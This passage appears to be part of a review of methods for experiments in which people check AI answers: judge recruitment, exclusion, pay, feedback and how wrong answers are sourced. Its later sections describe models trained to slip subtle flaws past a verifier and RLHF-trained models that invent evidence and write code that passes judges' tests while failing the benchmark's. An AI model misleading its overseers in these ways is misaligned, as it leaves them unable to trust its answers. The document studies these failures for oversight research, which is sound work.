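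The evidence is modest, though. The interaction between highlighting and difficulty was significant for accepting the AI's wrong prediction (p = 0.039) but not for choosing the right profession (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues did not analyse the biographies that the AI got right. Highlighting might also have made people reject more correct predictions on easy biographies, which would mean that it made them more sceptical of the AI without making them better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

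*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) splits its results by how familiar each judge was with the problem. The judges were high-school graduates, who saw AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For each problem, they first said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to solve it with more time, or could not solve it. On familiar problems, the AI's reasoning helped most, either in full or as a summary. On problems they were not confident of solving, an explanation with arguments both for and against the answer helped most.

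This kind of split matters for choosing a format, but the samples are small. For each format, 25 people judged eight problems each, so the results for familiar and unfamiliar problems each come from part of 200 verdicts. People rated their own familiarity, and some probably overestimated it. Only those who claimed to know the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which could explain part of any difference between the two groups.

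### Testing whether expertise changes a format's effect

Pooling experts and novices can hide opposite effects. Suppose that adding an explanation changes the share of wrong answers that judges accept as follows:

| Judges | Answer alone | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Novices | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| Equal numbers of both | 42.5% | 42.5% | 0 |
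| Four novices for every expert | 44% | 53% | +9 points |

If an explanation helps experts as much as it hurts novices, it will seem to do nothing in an experiment with equal numbers of each. With mostly novices, it will seem harmful, and a reader might wrongly advise experts not to use it. Expertise seems to matter in a similar way when an AI declines to give advice on some questions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), this made non-experts less likely to accept the AI's advice than a control group, but seems to have made experts more likely to accept it. The pattern was significant in a comparison between phases of the study (p = 0.022).

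Researchers often test each group separately and conclude that a format helps one group because only that group's result is significant. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 doctors correct advice about X-rays, with or without markings on the image (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 2023). The markings raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians in internal or emergency medicine (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.120). The gains differ by only 2.3 points. A rough test based on the published p-values gives p of about 0.5 for that difference, so there is little evidence that the markings helped the non-radiologists more.

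The advice in that experiment was also always correct, so the markings may have helped only by making doctors more willing to accept it. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), a study of how programmers adopt AI-written JavaScript, has the same limitation because all the code was free of errors.

The direct test is a single regression with an interaction between format and expertise. In the terms of signal detection theory, a judge accepts an answer with a probability P, where:

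z(P) = d′ × g − c

Here g is +½ for a correct answer and −½ for a wrong one. The experimenter then lets discriminability depend on the format and the judge:

d′ = a₀ + a₁X + a₂E + a₃XE

X is 1 for the new format and 0 for the old one, and E is the judge's expertise on a scale from 0 to 1. A similar equation describes c. The format's effect on d′ is a₁ + a₃E, so a₃ is the rate at which the effect changes with expertise. If a₁ is 0.6 and a₃ is −0.8, the format helps judges with expertise below 0.75 and harms those above it.

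Testing the interaction between format and expertise on accuracy alone can be misleading, because experts have less room to improve. Suppose a format raises d′ by 0.5 for everyone, and nobody leans towards accepting or rejecting. Novices who start at a d′ of 0.5 go from 60% to 69% accuracy, while experts who start at 2.5 go from 89% to 93%. The format would seem to help novices more than twice as much, though it improved discriminability equally for both groups.

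Job titles are a crude measure of expertise. In the 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, 4% of the non-radiologists diagnosed all eight X-rays correctly, while 3% of the radiologists got half or fewer right. The most relevant measure is usually the judge's unaided accuracy on the same kind of question.

These unaided questions must be separate from the ones that serve as the baseline for the comparison. Suppose all the judges are equally skilled and would each get 70% of questions right with or without a new format. On ten baseline questions, about a third of the judges will score six or fewer by bad luck, averaging 54%. If the experimenter classes them as novices, they will seem to gain 16 points from the new format when their accuracy returns to 70%. Judges who scored eight or more, averaging 85%, will be classed as experts and will seem to lose 15 points. The experimenter would conclude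 that the format helps novices and harms experts, although it has no effect.

A study that compares experts with novices needs enough experts, and general samples contain few. In *Show me the evidence*, people said they had full knowledge of only 2.5% of the claims, so the finding that familiarity did not affect agreement with the AI is weak evidence about experts. Adding novices does not make up for a shortage of experts. If individual judges vary equally in both groups, 20 experts and 200 novices give about as precise an estimate of the interaction between expertise and format as 36 of each. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* had only ten radiology residents, five with more experience and five with less, and sensibly treated the comparison as exploratory.

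## Recruiting, training, paying and giving feedback to judges

Most studies of output formats use students or paid online workers as judges because experts are scarce. The choice of judges affects measured accuracy and sometimes the measured difference between formats. The table compares five of the studies above with *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), in which people solved and graded grade-school mathematics problems. Two of the six studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

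| Study | Where the judges came from | Condition for taking part | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Referrals to an annotation company | Enough agreement with other judges, and good written explanations | 21 of 30 |
| Michael and colleagues | A university debating team, the research team and a master's student | At least a year of competitive debate, for the debating team | 19 |
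| Zhu and colleagues | Undergraduates | A pass in a test of mathematics and English reading | 19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Announcements in class | Aged 18 or over and comfortable reading English | 50 of 64 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Prolific | At least 97% of past work approved | 192 |
| *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* | Prolific | Secondary education, over 99% of past work approved, three correct answers to validation questions | 195 |

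A demanding test can select judges who don't need the format's help, as probably happened with Zhu and colleagues' undergraduates. But admitting everyone can let in judges who click at random, and if they make up a fifth of the total, a true difference of 10 points between two formats will look like 8. Lim and colleagues admitted nearly anyone, so careless clicking may have affected their percentages, but their judges are also more like the people who read AI answers every day.

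Lim and colleagues had each participant judge all six formats, so when 13 of the 64 participants gave up before the end, every format lost the same people. If each person had judged only one format, more people might have given up on a tedious one, leaving it with only the most patient judges.

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and six of them belonged to the research team. Someone who has argued for wrong answers knows how such arguments are made, and a researcher who hopes that debate will work may read debates more carefully. Outsiders might therefore have fallen short of these judges' 84% accuracy.

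Khan and colleagues chose not to select judges by accuracy, because someone supervising an AI on questions with no known answers couldn't do so either. They gave 30 workers 24 trial questions, then removed the quarter who agreed least with the other workers and anyone whose written explanations the researchers rated as low quality. Afterwards, they found that ranking the workers by accuracy would have given a very similar order. That similarity depends on most judges being right most of the time. If wrong answers are persuasive enough to fool the majority, the few judges who see through them will have the lowest agreement, and this rule would remove them.

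### Excluding judges

Researchers often remove judges who perform no better than chance, because they may not have been trying. This raises measured accuracy even if everyone was trying. Suppose one group of judges uses format A and another uses format B, and each judge checks 20 answers, half of them wrong. Judges have a 60% chance of being right about each answer with format A and a 70% chance with format B. The experimenter then removes everyone who got 10 or fewer right.

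| | Format A | Format B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all judges | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Share of judges removed | 24% | 5% | |
| Accuracy of the remaining judges | 64.7% | 71.1% | 6.4 points |

All the removed judges were just unlucky. The rule removes more of them from the harder format, which shrinks the measured difference between the formats by about a third.

Removing judges does less harm when there is more evidence about each of them. Kirchner and colleagues, who excluded four of their 75 contractors, had over 200 verdicts per person on average. A judge who is right 60% of the time would score 50% or less on that many only about once in 700 tries. Each contractor also judged solutions from every source, so removing one didn't take data from only one condition. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by selecting judges on separate questions before the main test.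 Even a fair exclusion rule changes whom the result describes, because people who can't check an answer in any format are the kind of weak judges that scalable oversight research is about.

Researchers should choose their rule for excluding judges before they see the results. They could reasonably exclude judges who answer too fast, those who answer too slowly, those who fail an attention check, those who perform at chance, or nobody. If the five results were independent, a researcher who tried all five options would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good formats. The real chance is lower because the options mostly keep the same judges, but it is still above the 5% that readers expect.

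Small differences between formats are the easiest to create or erase by choosing which participants to exclude. Zhou and colleagues found that people took an average of 64.7 seconds per question with plain text and 57.9 with the graph display, with standard deviations of about 41 seconds and about 31 people per format. One person who averaged 150 seconds would raise a group's mean by almost 3 seconds, so keeping or excluding one or two slow people could change much of the 6.8-second difference.

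In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people learned to solve mathematics problems with the help of one or more AI agents. The team recruited 614 people on Prolific and kept the 315 who passed its attention and authenticity checks. It had published its exclusion rules beforehand, so it couldn't have chosen them to suit the result.

An exclusion rule can also remove the wrong people. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, treated random numbers, random strings and "I don't know" as low-effort answers and removed participants who entered them. That may suit a task in which everyone should be able to write something, but in a study that lets judges abstain, it would remove people for honestly saying they don't know.

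### Training and feedback

Judges usually need some training to use an unfamiliar format. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked AI-written sentences for factual accuracy after a short tutorial and a quiz. Khan and colleagues trained their judges for a week on 24 questions and showed them the right answer after each question. The questions were divided equally among debate and consultancy, each with and without the chance to question the AI.

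Feedback like this also teaches judges things unrelated to the format. If the experimenters plant only arithmetic mistakes, for example, judges who learn the right answer after each trial will soon start to redo every sum. This helps them with written steps but not with bare answers, which contain no sums to redo. The steps will look more useful as the experiment goes on, but the advantage may disappear with an AI that does its sums correctly but misreads the question.

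Judges can also learn from feedback how often the answers are wrong. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a judge who learned the truth after every trial would soon have reason to reject everything. Khan and colleagues assigned each consultant's side at random so that judges couldn't predict the remaining ones by counting. If exactly half of each judge's consultants had been wrong, a judge who had agreed with the first few would have had reason to doubt the rest.

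Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judges. This was especially important in their experiment because the judges were told the right answer after every debate and could have learned to treat a delay as a clue.

They gave feedback because they wanted to know how well people could do after correcting their mistakes, and they had time to collect only a limited number of debates. They acknowledge that people may not get such feedback when supervising real AI systems. Khan and colleagues instead trained judges on easy questions about magazine articles, tested them on hard questions about science-fiction stories, and gave no feedback after training. Judges could therefore learn how debates work without learning what wrong answers to the test questions tend to look like.

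There is little evidence that judges in these experiments improved much with practice. Bowman and colleagues' participants hardly improved, even though they saw the right answer after every question, possibly because an exam covering dozens of subjects offers few patterns to learn. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges had given 2,362 verdicts, about 112 each, before the final test. Their accuracy in debates that they only read ranged from 86% to 92% across all the experiments with GPT-4 debaters. But the questions and the AI's instructions changed between experiments, which could have hidden some learning.

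Practice could still have affected comparisons between formats. Michael and colleagues added consultancies four months after the first debates, so the judges in consultancies were more experienced on average. If experience made judges more accurate, debate's real lead would be larger than the observed 10 points. But the consultants were also more experienced, including at defending wrong answers, so practice could have either raised or lowered debate's measured lead.

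Feedback can teach judges to spot mistakes from one source. An experimenter can test for this by ending with a block of trials that has no feedback and takes its wrong answers from a different source. If one format's lead over the others disappears in this block, the judges had probably learned to spot one kind of mistake.

### Paying for accuracy

Paying a flat sum per task rewards speed. *Pushback in a Haystack* paid $4.50 for 15 minutes' work, or $18 an hour, but a judge who finished in five minutes would have earned the equivalent of $54 an hour. Khan and colleagues paid $35 an hour, which removes the reason to rush but doesn't reward care.

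Paying judges for each correct verdict often gives them only a weak incentive to be careful. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* paid a bonus of 10 cents for each problem that participants solved or graded correctly. Suppose a judge who earns this bonus can accept an answer without reading it or spend 45 seconds checking it. If half of the answers are wrong, and checking raises the chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 75%, checking earns an extra 2.5 cents, or $2 an hour. If only a tenth are wrong, and checking raises the chance from 90% to 95%, it earns an extra half a cent, or 40 cents an hour. The same bonus is therefore a much weaker incentive to check when the AI is usually right, which is when judges are most likely to stop checking.

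Judges who state probabilities need a different kind of reward, a *proper scoring rule*, which gives them the best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. The table shows the average scores a judge can expect under three rules if they think an answer is 70% likely to be correct. Higher is better in every column, and p is the probability the judge gives to the outcome that turns out to be true.

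| Judge states | Linear rule: p | Quadratic rule: 1 − (1 − p)² | Logarithmic rule: log₂(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | −1.00 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.88 |
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.73 | −1.35 |

The linear rule seems fair but rewards exaggeration. The other two are proper, and the logarithmic rule punishes confident mistakes the most.

A proper scoring rule works only if judges understand it. Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score during training, and many concluded that they should always state the highest possible confidence. The team removed the score, told judges to state their real confidence and had them spend one to two hours on a calibration game. Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule and showed judges the score they would get if each answer were correct. They ranked judges on a leaderboard but paid them by the hour regardless of score. In debates, their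 judges were fairly well calibrated, though overconfident when most certain, while Khan and colleagues' judges were underconfident.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether money makes people more careful with an AI's answers. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say that they didn't know. Some could also ask an AI, chosen because it got nearly all of these questions wrong. In the versions with stakes, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of two of the five experiments, with 812 and 843 participants.

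| | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not money was at stake. In Study 2, those with money at stake lost an average of more than 6 cents per question and would have done better by declining every time. Stakes did make people ask the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. In Study 3, for example, they asked it on 4.5 of six questions with stakes, compared with 5.3 without.

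Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants couldn't have been sensibly relying on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had no easy way to know how often it was wrong. When the team tried three leading models, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so it was reasonable to expect good advice. The experiments show that people rarely hold back once an AI has given them an answer, but not that they would ignore signs that the answer is wrong.

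The effect of stakes is also hard to interpret. Since the AI was almost always wrong, judges who trusted it less would do better even if they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To find out whether pay improves discriminability or only makes judges warier, an experimenter would need to mix in correct advice and also measure how often judges reject it.

Details of the procedure changed the results too. In Study 2, participants were told about the stakes once, at the start, and the stakes did not significantly affect how often they declined to answer. In Study 3, they saw a reminder before each question, and the stakes made them decline more often both with and without the AI. Recchia and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy had no effect, which could easily happen if judges forgot about it. Marcoccia and colleagues also dropped the confidence ratings in Study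 3 because they suspected that the ratings had encouraged people to guess. Without AI or stakes, 17% of answers were "I don't know" in Study 2, compared with 32% in Study 3. Different people took part, so the ratings may not be the only cause, but researchers who add confidence ratings to a study of formats should check whether they change the verdicts.

### Judges who use a chatbot

All of these designs assume the judge is a person working without outside help. But an online participant can paste the question into a chatbot, or can be a program that completes studies for money. The weak judge is then as capable as the AI whose answers the experimenter wants people to check.

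Suppose that judges working without a chatbot are right 60% of the time with format A and 70% with format B, but 30% of participants use a chatbot that is right 95% of the time with either. Measured accuracy will be 70.5% for A and 77.5% for B, so both formats will look better than they are, and the difference between them will shrink from 10 points to 7. Hiding the text from judges gives only partial protection, because a chatbot may have been trained on it. The stories in the debate experiments are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on them.

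The usual quality filters may not help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* admitted only people who had completed at least 100 tasks with at least 99% approval, and almost half of them still failed its checks. The paper gives the spread of automated agents on crowdsourcing websites as the likely reason, though careless people fail these checks too. Filtering by accuracy could even make the problem worse, because a chatbot will pass a mathematics test that some honest people fail.

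Some studies also try to stop participants from using AI. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* used scripts to detect bots, disabled copying and pasting, and warned participants that it would reject anyone who used AI, although it allowed calculators. *Pushback in a Haystack* asked participants to write out a phrase by hand after another study had reported many bots among Chinese-speaking participants. Participants can still get around these measures, for example by photographing the screen with a phone, or by writing out the phrase and then asking a chatbot about the rest. Neither study reports how many chatbot users its measures caught or missed, so it is hard to say how well they work.

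Bonuses might also make judges more tempted to use chatbots. But people in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments used the AI less when there were stakes, perhaps because a wrong answer cost them money. A bonus without a penalty might have a different effect.

The film questions suggest a way to detect chatbot use. An experimenter could find questions to which popular chatbots predictably give the same wrong answers, then include a few of them in the condition without AI. A participant who gives several of those wrong answers has probably consulted a chatbot. The experimenter would have to replace the questions often, since newer models may answer them correctly. Supervised laboratory sessions are more reliable, but they make it much harder to recruit large numbers of judges.

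## Where the wrong answers come from

Judges' scores also depend on which mistakes the experimenter asks them to catch. Some experiments use *natural errors*, which a model makes when answering questions normally. Others use *planted errors*, which experimenters insert into correct answers. The third kind is *adversarially optimized answers*, which are wrong answers from a system that researchers have trained or selected to get them past a judge.

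The paint solution is an adversarially optimized answer. An experimenter could instead have changed 2.875 to 3.25 in a correct solution, or asked a weak model the question repeatedly until it made a mistake. All three methods could produce the same wrong answer of 100 dollars each, but the text around the mistake would differ, so judges might catch it in one version and miss it in another.

### Natural errors

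To collect natural errors, the experimenter gives a model questions with known answers and keeps its wrong answers. People who use that model for similar questions will see the same kinds of mistakes, so natural errors are the best basis for estimating how many mistakes users would miss.

A model's own mistakes are awkward for comparing formats because the model makes different mistakes in each one. A model that writes out its steps usually gets more questions right than one that gives a bare answer, and the questions it still gets wrong tend to be hard. Suppose judges accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, whichever format they see. They would then accept a larger share of the wrong answers that come with steps, because a larger share of those are answers to hard questions.

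| | Bare answers | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 20 | 18 |
| Share of wrong answers that judges accept | 40% | 56% |

Written steps look much worse, although the two formats are equally checkable on easy questions and equally checkable on hard ones.

Experimenters can avoid this by keeping only the questions that the model gets wrong in every format. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) similarly compared a model before and after training, measuring false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong. But this narrows the result. In the example, at most 20 of the 100 questions would remain, and 18 of them would be hard. The experiment would then be unlikely to detect that a format is good at exposing careless slips on easy questions.

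Someone also has to notice a natural error before an experiment can use it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code. Their natural errors were programming answers that a human rater had marked down, citing a clear problem. A set like this leaves out every mistake the rater missed, and those mistakes matter most for false acceptance.

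The same team found signs that raters miss many errors. They ran the critic on a large number of answers, most of them not code, that a rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers, but they suggest that judges will look better than they are if they are tested on errors that people caught. Answer keys and automatic tests avoid this problem, but they exist only for some tasks.

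Natural errors are also scarce on questions that a model can do, so an experimenter who wants difficult cases has to search for them. McAleese and colleagues did this with competitive programming problems. They sampled solutions to each problem until one had passed the tests and one had failed, then gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the one that worked, without running the code. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder. Each pair contains a real mistake by a real model, but its difficulty depends on how long the experimenter kept sampling, so the contractors' accuracy does not estimate how they would do on the model's everyday answers.

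### Planted errors

Experimenters who plant an error know exactly where it is, have a correct version for comparison, and can put the same error into every format, as Lim and colleagues did with six formats. The kind of error they choose can change the result a great deal.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested three kinds of reasoning error on 800 people. Each person saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers created the errors by editing reasoning they had already checked for mistakes. They removed a step the verdict depended on, reversed such a step so that the reasoning contradicted itself, or added a plausible detail that neither the picture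 nor the description supported. Two people reviewed a sample of 120 edited versions and found the intended error in 95.8% and an additional, unintended one in 3.3%.

The table shows how many people reported an error. About half of the verdicts were wrong by the standard of the benchmark that supplied the situations.

| Reasoning | All verdicts | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
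| No planted error | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented fact | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People found contradictions and invented facts far more often than missing steps, which leave nothing on the page to notice. If d′ is computed using error reports instead of acceptances, people's ability to detect an error is about 0.75 for missing steps and about 1.5 for the other two types.

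A wrong verdict made people more likely to report an error in every row, including the one where the team had planted none. Their d′ for missing steps was lower with a wrong verdict (about 0.56) than with a correct one (about 1.25). People who disliked the verdict seem to have been readier to report an error without being better at telling when there was one. These figures are rough, because each cell holds only about 100 people, so 4% is about four people. It is also arguable whether the 27% were mistaken, because reasoning that leads to a wrong verdict probably contains an error, even if nobody planted it.

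Similarly, an experimenter who plants errors by removing steps will sometimes count a sensible reader as having missed a mistake. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. In the paint problem, for example, few people would call it an error if a solution didn't mention that paint is sold only in whole gallons.

The mix of planted errors also affects how many of them people catch. Park and colleagues found that missing steps were the most common kind of error in untampered reasoning from six models. At the rates in the table, people catch about 58% of errors if the experimenter plants the three kinds in equal numbers, but about 51% if missing steps make up 60% of the errors and the other two kinds 20% each. The mix can have a proportionally larger effect on a comparison of formats. A format that helps people catch 15 percentage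 points more contradictions, and no more of the other kinds, would gain 5 points overall with the equal mix and 3 points with the other.

The wording around a planted error also affects how many people find it. Park and colleagues rewrote the reasoning in a hedged, neutral or confident tone, and people reported errors in 50.4%, 47.0% and 40.5% of the versions, respectively. These averages seem to include the reasoning with no planted error, since the average for the three kinds of error alone would be close to 58%. The drop may therefore partly reflect a general reluctance to report errors in confident text. Either way, judges may catch more errors planted in cautious prose than they would in the confident prose of a real assistant.

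Planted errors can be as subtle as natural ones. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in model-written code and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each answer. They were less likely to report all the serious problems in code with planted bugs than in code with natural ones, and the planted bugs were more severe.

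This shows that experimenters can make planted errors as hard to find as they like. It doesn't show that inserted bugs are harder to find than natural bugs in general, because a person had already caught each of the natural ones. The remaining problem is which kinds of mistakes people think to plant. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on code with inserted bugs, and it learned to ignore many types of error that were rare among those bugs. They call the difference between inserted bugs and a model's natural mistakes a key limitation, and suggest training models to insert the bugs. Human judges who get feedback on planted errors could also learn to overlook the types that are rarely planted.

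An edit can also leave traces unrelated to the mistake. If the experimenter changes 2.875 to 3.25 in the paint solution but forgets to change "3 gallons" in the next line, a judge can reject the solution without doing any division. To check for such traces, McAleese and colleagues trained models of various sizes to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. This is a good sign, because a model too weak to understand the code would have to rely on traces of the edit, while a large model may succeed by finding the bug.

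### Answers optimized to get past a checker

Kirchner and colleagues needed convincing wrong solutions to train their *verifier*, the small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. These came from the same large model that wrote the right ones. For each problem, they gave the model one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, they asked it for a detailed explanation and an answer. In the deceptive role, they also asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer, and warned it of negative feedback if the flaw was too obvious.

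The reward follows two rules. A solution that suits its role should earn more than one that doesn't, where right solutions suit the helpful role and wrong solutions suit the deceptive one. Among solutions that suit the role, those that the verifier finds more convincing should earn more. In the version that worked best, the team compared each solution's score with the average score of the model's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If s is the difference, the reward is:

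- −1, if s is zero or less
- s, if s is positive and the solution suits the role
- −s, if s is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role

Suppose the model makes three attempts at the paint problem in the deceptive role. One is muddled and scores below average. The other two are clear and score 0.8 above average, but one gives 75 dollars as its answer and the other gives 100. The muddled attempt gets a reward of −1, the clear right one gets −0.8 and the clear wrong one gets +0.8. This is an exception to the first rule, because the muddled attempt gets the lowest reward even if its answer is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because it made training more stable.

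In each training round, the team first trained the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the untrained model and all earlier rounds, then trained the large model against this verifier. The team reset both models to their starting state before the next round, and only the verifier's examples changed. In the run that supplied solutions for the main human experiment, the verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the large model's compute.

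The team also tested whether the two roles had developed different styles by training a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. By the end of the first round, the classifier was almost perfect, with an area under the curve close to 1. Throughout the last round, it did no better than guessing (about 0.5). When the reward instead gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't suit its role, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

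One early solution shows how different the styles could be. The problem asked how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after a seller sold 60% of them. The model wrote several paragraphs about the seller's lack of a plan and the workings of fate, and never reached the answer, 48. The verifier still gave this solution a high score. A verifier that later trains on many solutions like this can learn to reject rambling instead of checking the arithmetic, and Kirchner and colleagues think they do little to make it more robust.

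Human judges could take the same shortcut. Suppose 90% of the wrong answers in an experiment have a recognisable style, and only 10% of the correct answers share it. Judges who reject everything in that style would accept 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 2.56, without checking any steps. The shortcut would not work on a model whose right and wrong answers look alike. The classifier result is not evidence that people do this. They would probably need feedback or a lot of practice to notice a subtle style, but they would immediately notice one as odd as the lemonade solution's.

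To keep judges from using an answer's source as a shortcut, experimenters can take both right and wrong answers from every source. Kirchner and colleagues did this in their main human experiment, so judges could not tell whether a solution was right by recognising its source. Experimenters who plant errors in some answers can also make harmless edits to the correct ones. A small classifier is also an easy way to check the materials before any judge sees them.

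Even a subtle optimized error tests a format only against the system that produced it. The deceptive role learned to exploit a small model's weaknesses, which people don't always share. For example, a solution from the fourth round assigned 11 days to November, which many people would notice at a glance. Changing the attacker can also change the result. When Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against a model rewarded only for high scores, the verifiers became more robust to that kind of attack, but only sometimes to the other two kinds the team tried. An optimized answer that fools judges therefore shows a real weakness in the format, but if it doesn't fool them, a different optimizer might still succeed.

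### Errors that survive training on human approval

A model can also learn to get wrong answers past people without anyone intending it. This can happen in ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's ratings, then reward the first model for answers with high predicted ratings.

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with two small models of about 7 billion parameters each. For questions about stories from QuALITY, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. A judge with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The team trained this model separately with two reward models. One had learned to predict people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other had learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. For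 programming problems, the team approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because judges in a pilot had typically written two or three simple tests for each program. Experienced student programmers then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

In all three cases, the model's accuracy hardly changed, but judges accepted far more of its wrong answers.

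| Task and training signal | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | Rise in answers approved (points) | Due to wrong answers | Due to correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 | +10.8 | −4.8 |
| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 | +8.4 | +1.0 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 | +14.3 | 0.0 |

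The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published figures. Accepting any answer raises the approval rate, but accepting a wrong one raises the judges' error rate and accepting a correct one lowers it. If the model's accuracy stays the same, half the sum of the changes in the two rates is therefore due to wrong answers, and half the approval change minus the error change is due to correct ones. Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong answers. If judges had only become more willing to accept, they would have accepted more correct answers too, so their ability to tell right from wrong must have declined. In the first row, their error rate rose to 58.5% on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance.

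Judges made more mistakes after training because the wrong answers had become harder to recognize. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Reduced effort doesn't explain the extra mistakes, since judges used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

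Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had judges check 160 of the same questions. False acceptance rose much less, which suggests that the flawed training signal was mainly responsible. However, the explanations on the story questions were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "not sure". This fits Kirchner and colleagues' finding that training for correctness alone doesn't keep reasoning easy to check.

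These results may not fully apply to commercial assistants. The models were small, and the programming signal was a simple rule instead of human ratings. The paper's summary of the training data lists only the question and answer options as the story model's input, not the story, although some of the model's arguments seem to quote from it. If the model didn't have the story, it had to guess and then defend its guess, and training may have taught it to bluff. An assistant that can read the source has an easier way to earn approval, by answering correctly.

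### Advisers told to argue for a wrong answer

Debates and consultancies use assigned wrong answers, which are convenient because the experimenter can get one for any question and control exactly how many there are. But an adviser who is sincerely mistaken has reasons that led to the mistake, while one told to defend a falsehood may have good evidence against it and must work around that evidence.

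A model that argues badly for falsehoods makes judges seem more accurate than they are. Suppose that judges accept 80% of correct answers and 50% of the model's real mistakes, but only 15% of the wrong answers it is told to defend. Their balanced accuracy would be 82.5% in an experiment with assigned answers and 65% with the model's real mistakes. The weak AI consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues may have had this effect, since judges accepted their wrong answers far less often than those of the human consultants.

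In one case, the original story model in Wen and colleagues' experiment argued badly by explaining at length why answer A was correct and then arguing for answer B. The judge noticed the inconsistency. This model had chosen its own answers, but a model told to defend a wrong answer could easily contradict itself in the same way.

Weak advocacy also distorts comparisons between formats, because a feeble argument can reveal that an answer is wrong in a way that a bare answer can't. If judges accept 50% of wrong answers when they see only the answer and 15% when they also read a feeble argument, the experimenter will conclude that arguments help people catch mistakes. With a skilled advocate, judges might accept 50% or more of the wrong answers that come with arguments. The bias can also go the other way, because an adviser that sets out to deceive can choose the point that is hardest to check,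 which someone who is honestly mistaken wouldn't do.

Whether an error is deliberate or unintended can affect how easily it is detected. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that looks for signs of a wrong answer in a model's internal activity. Other researchers had reported that such a probe could almost perfectly pick out the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with the simple programming tests, the probe did little better than guessing. This result concerns a detection method, not human judges, but it is a good reason to doubt that success against deliberate falsehoods will carry over to ordinary mistakes.

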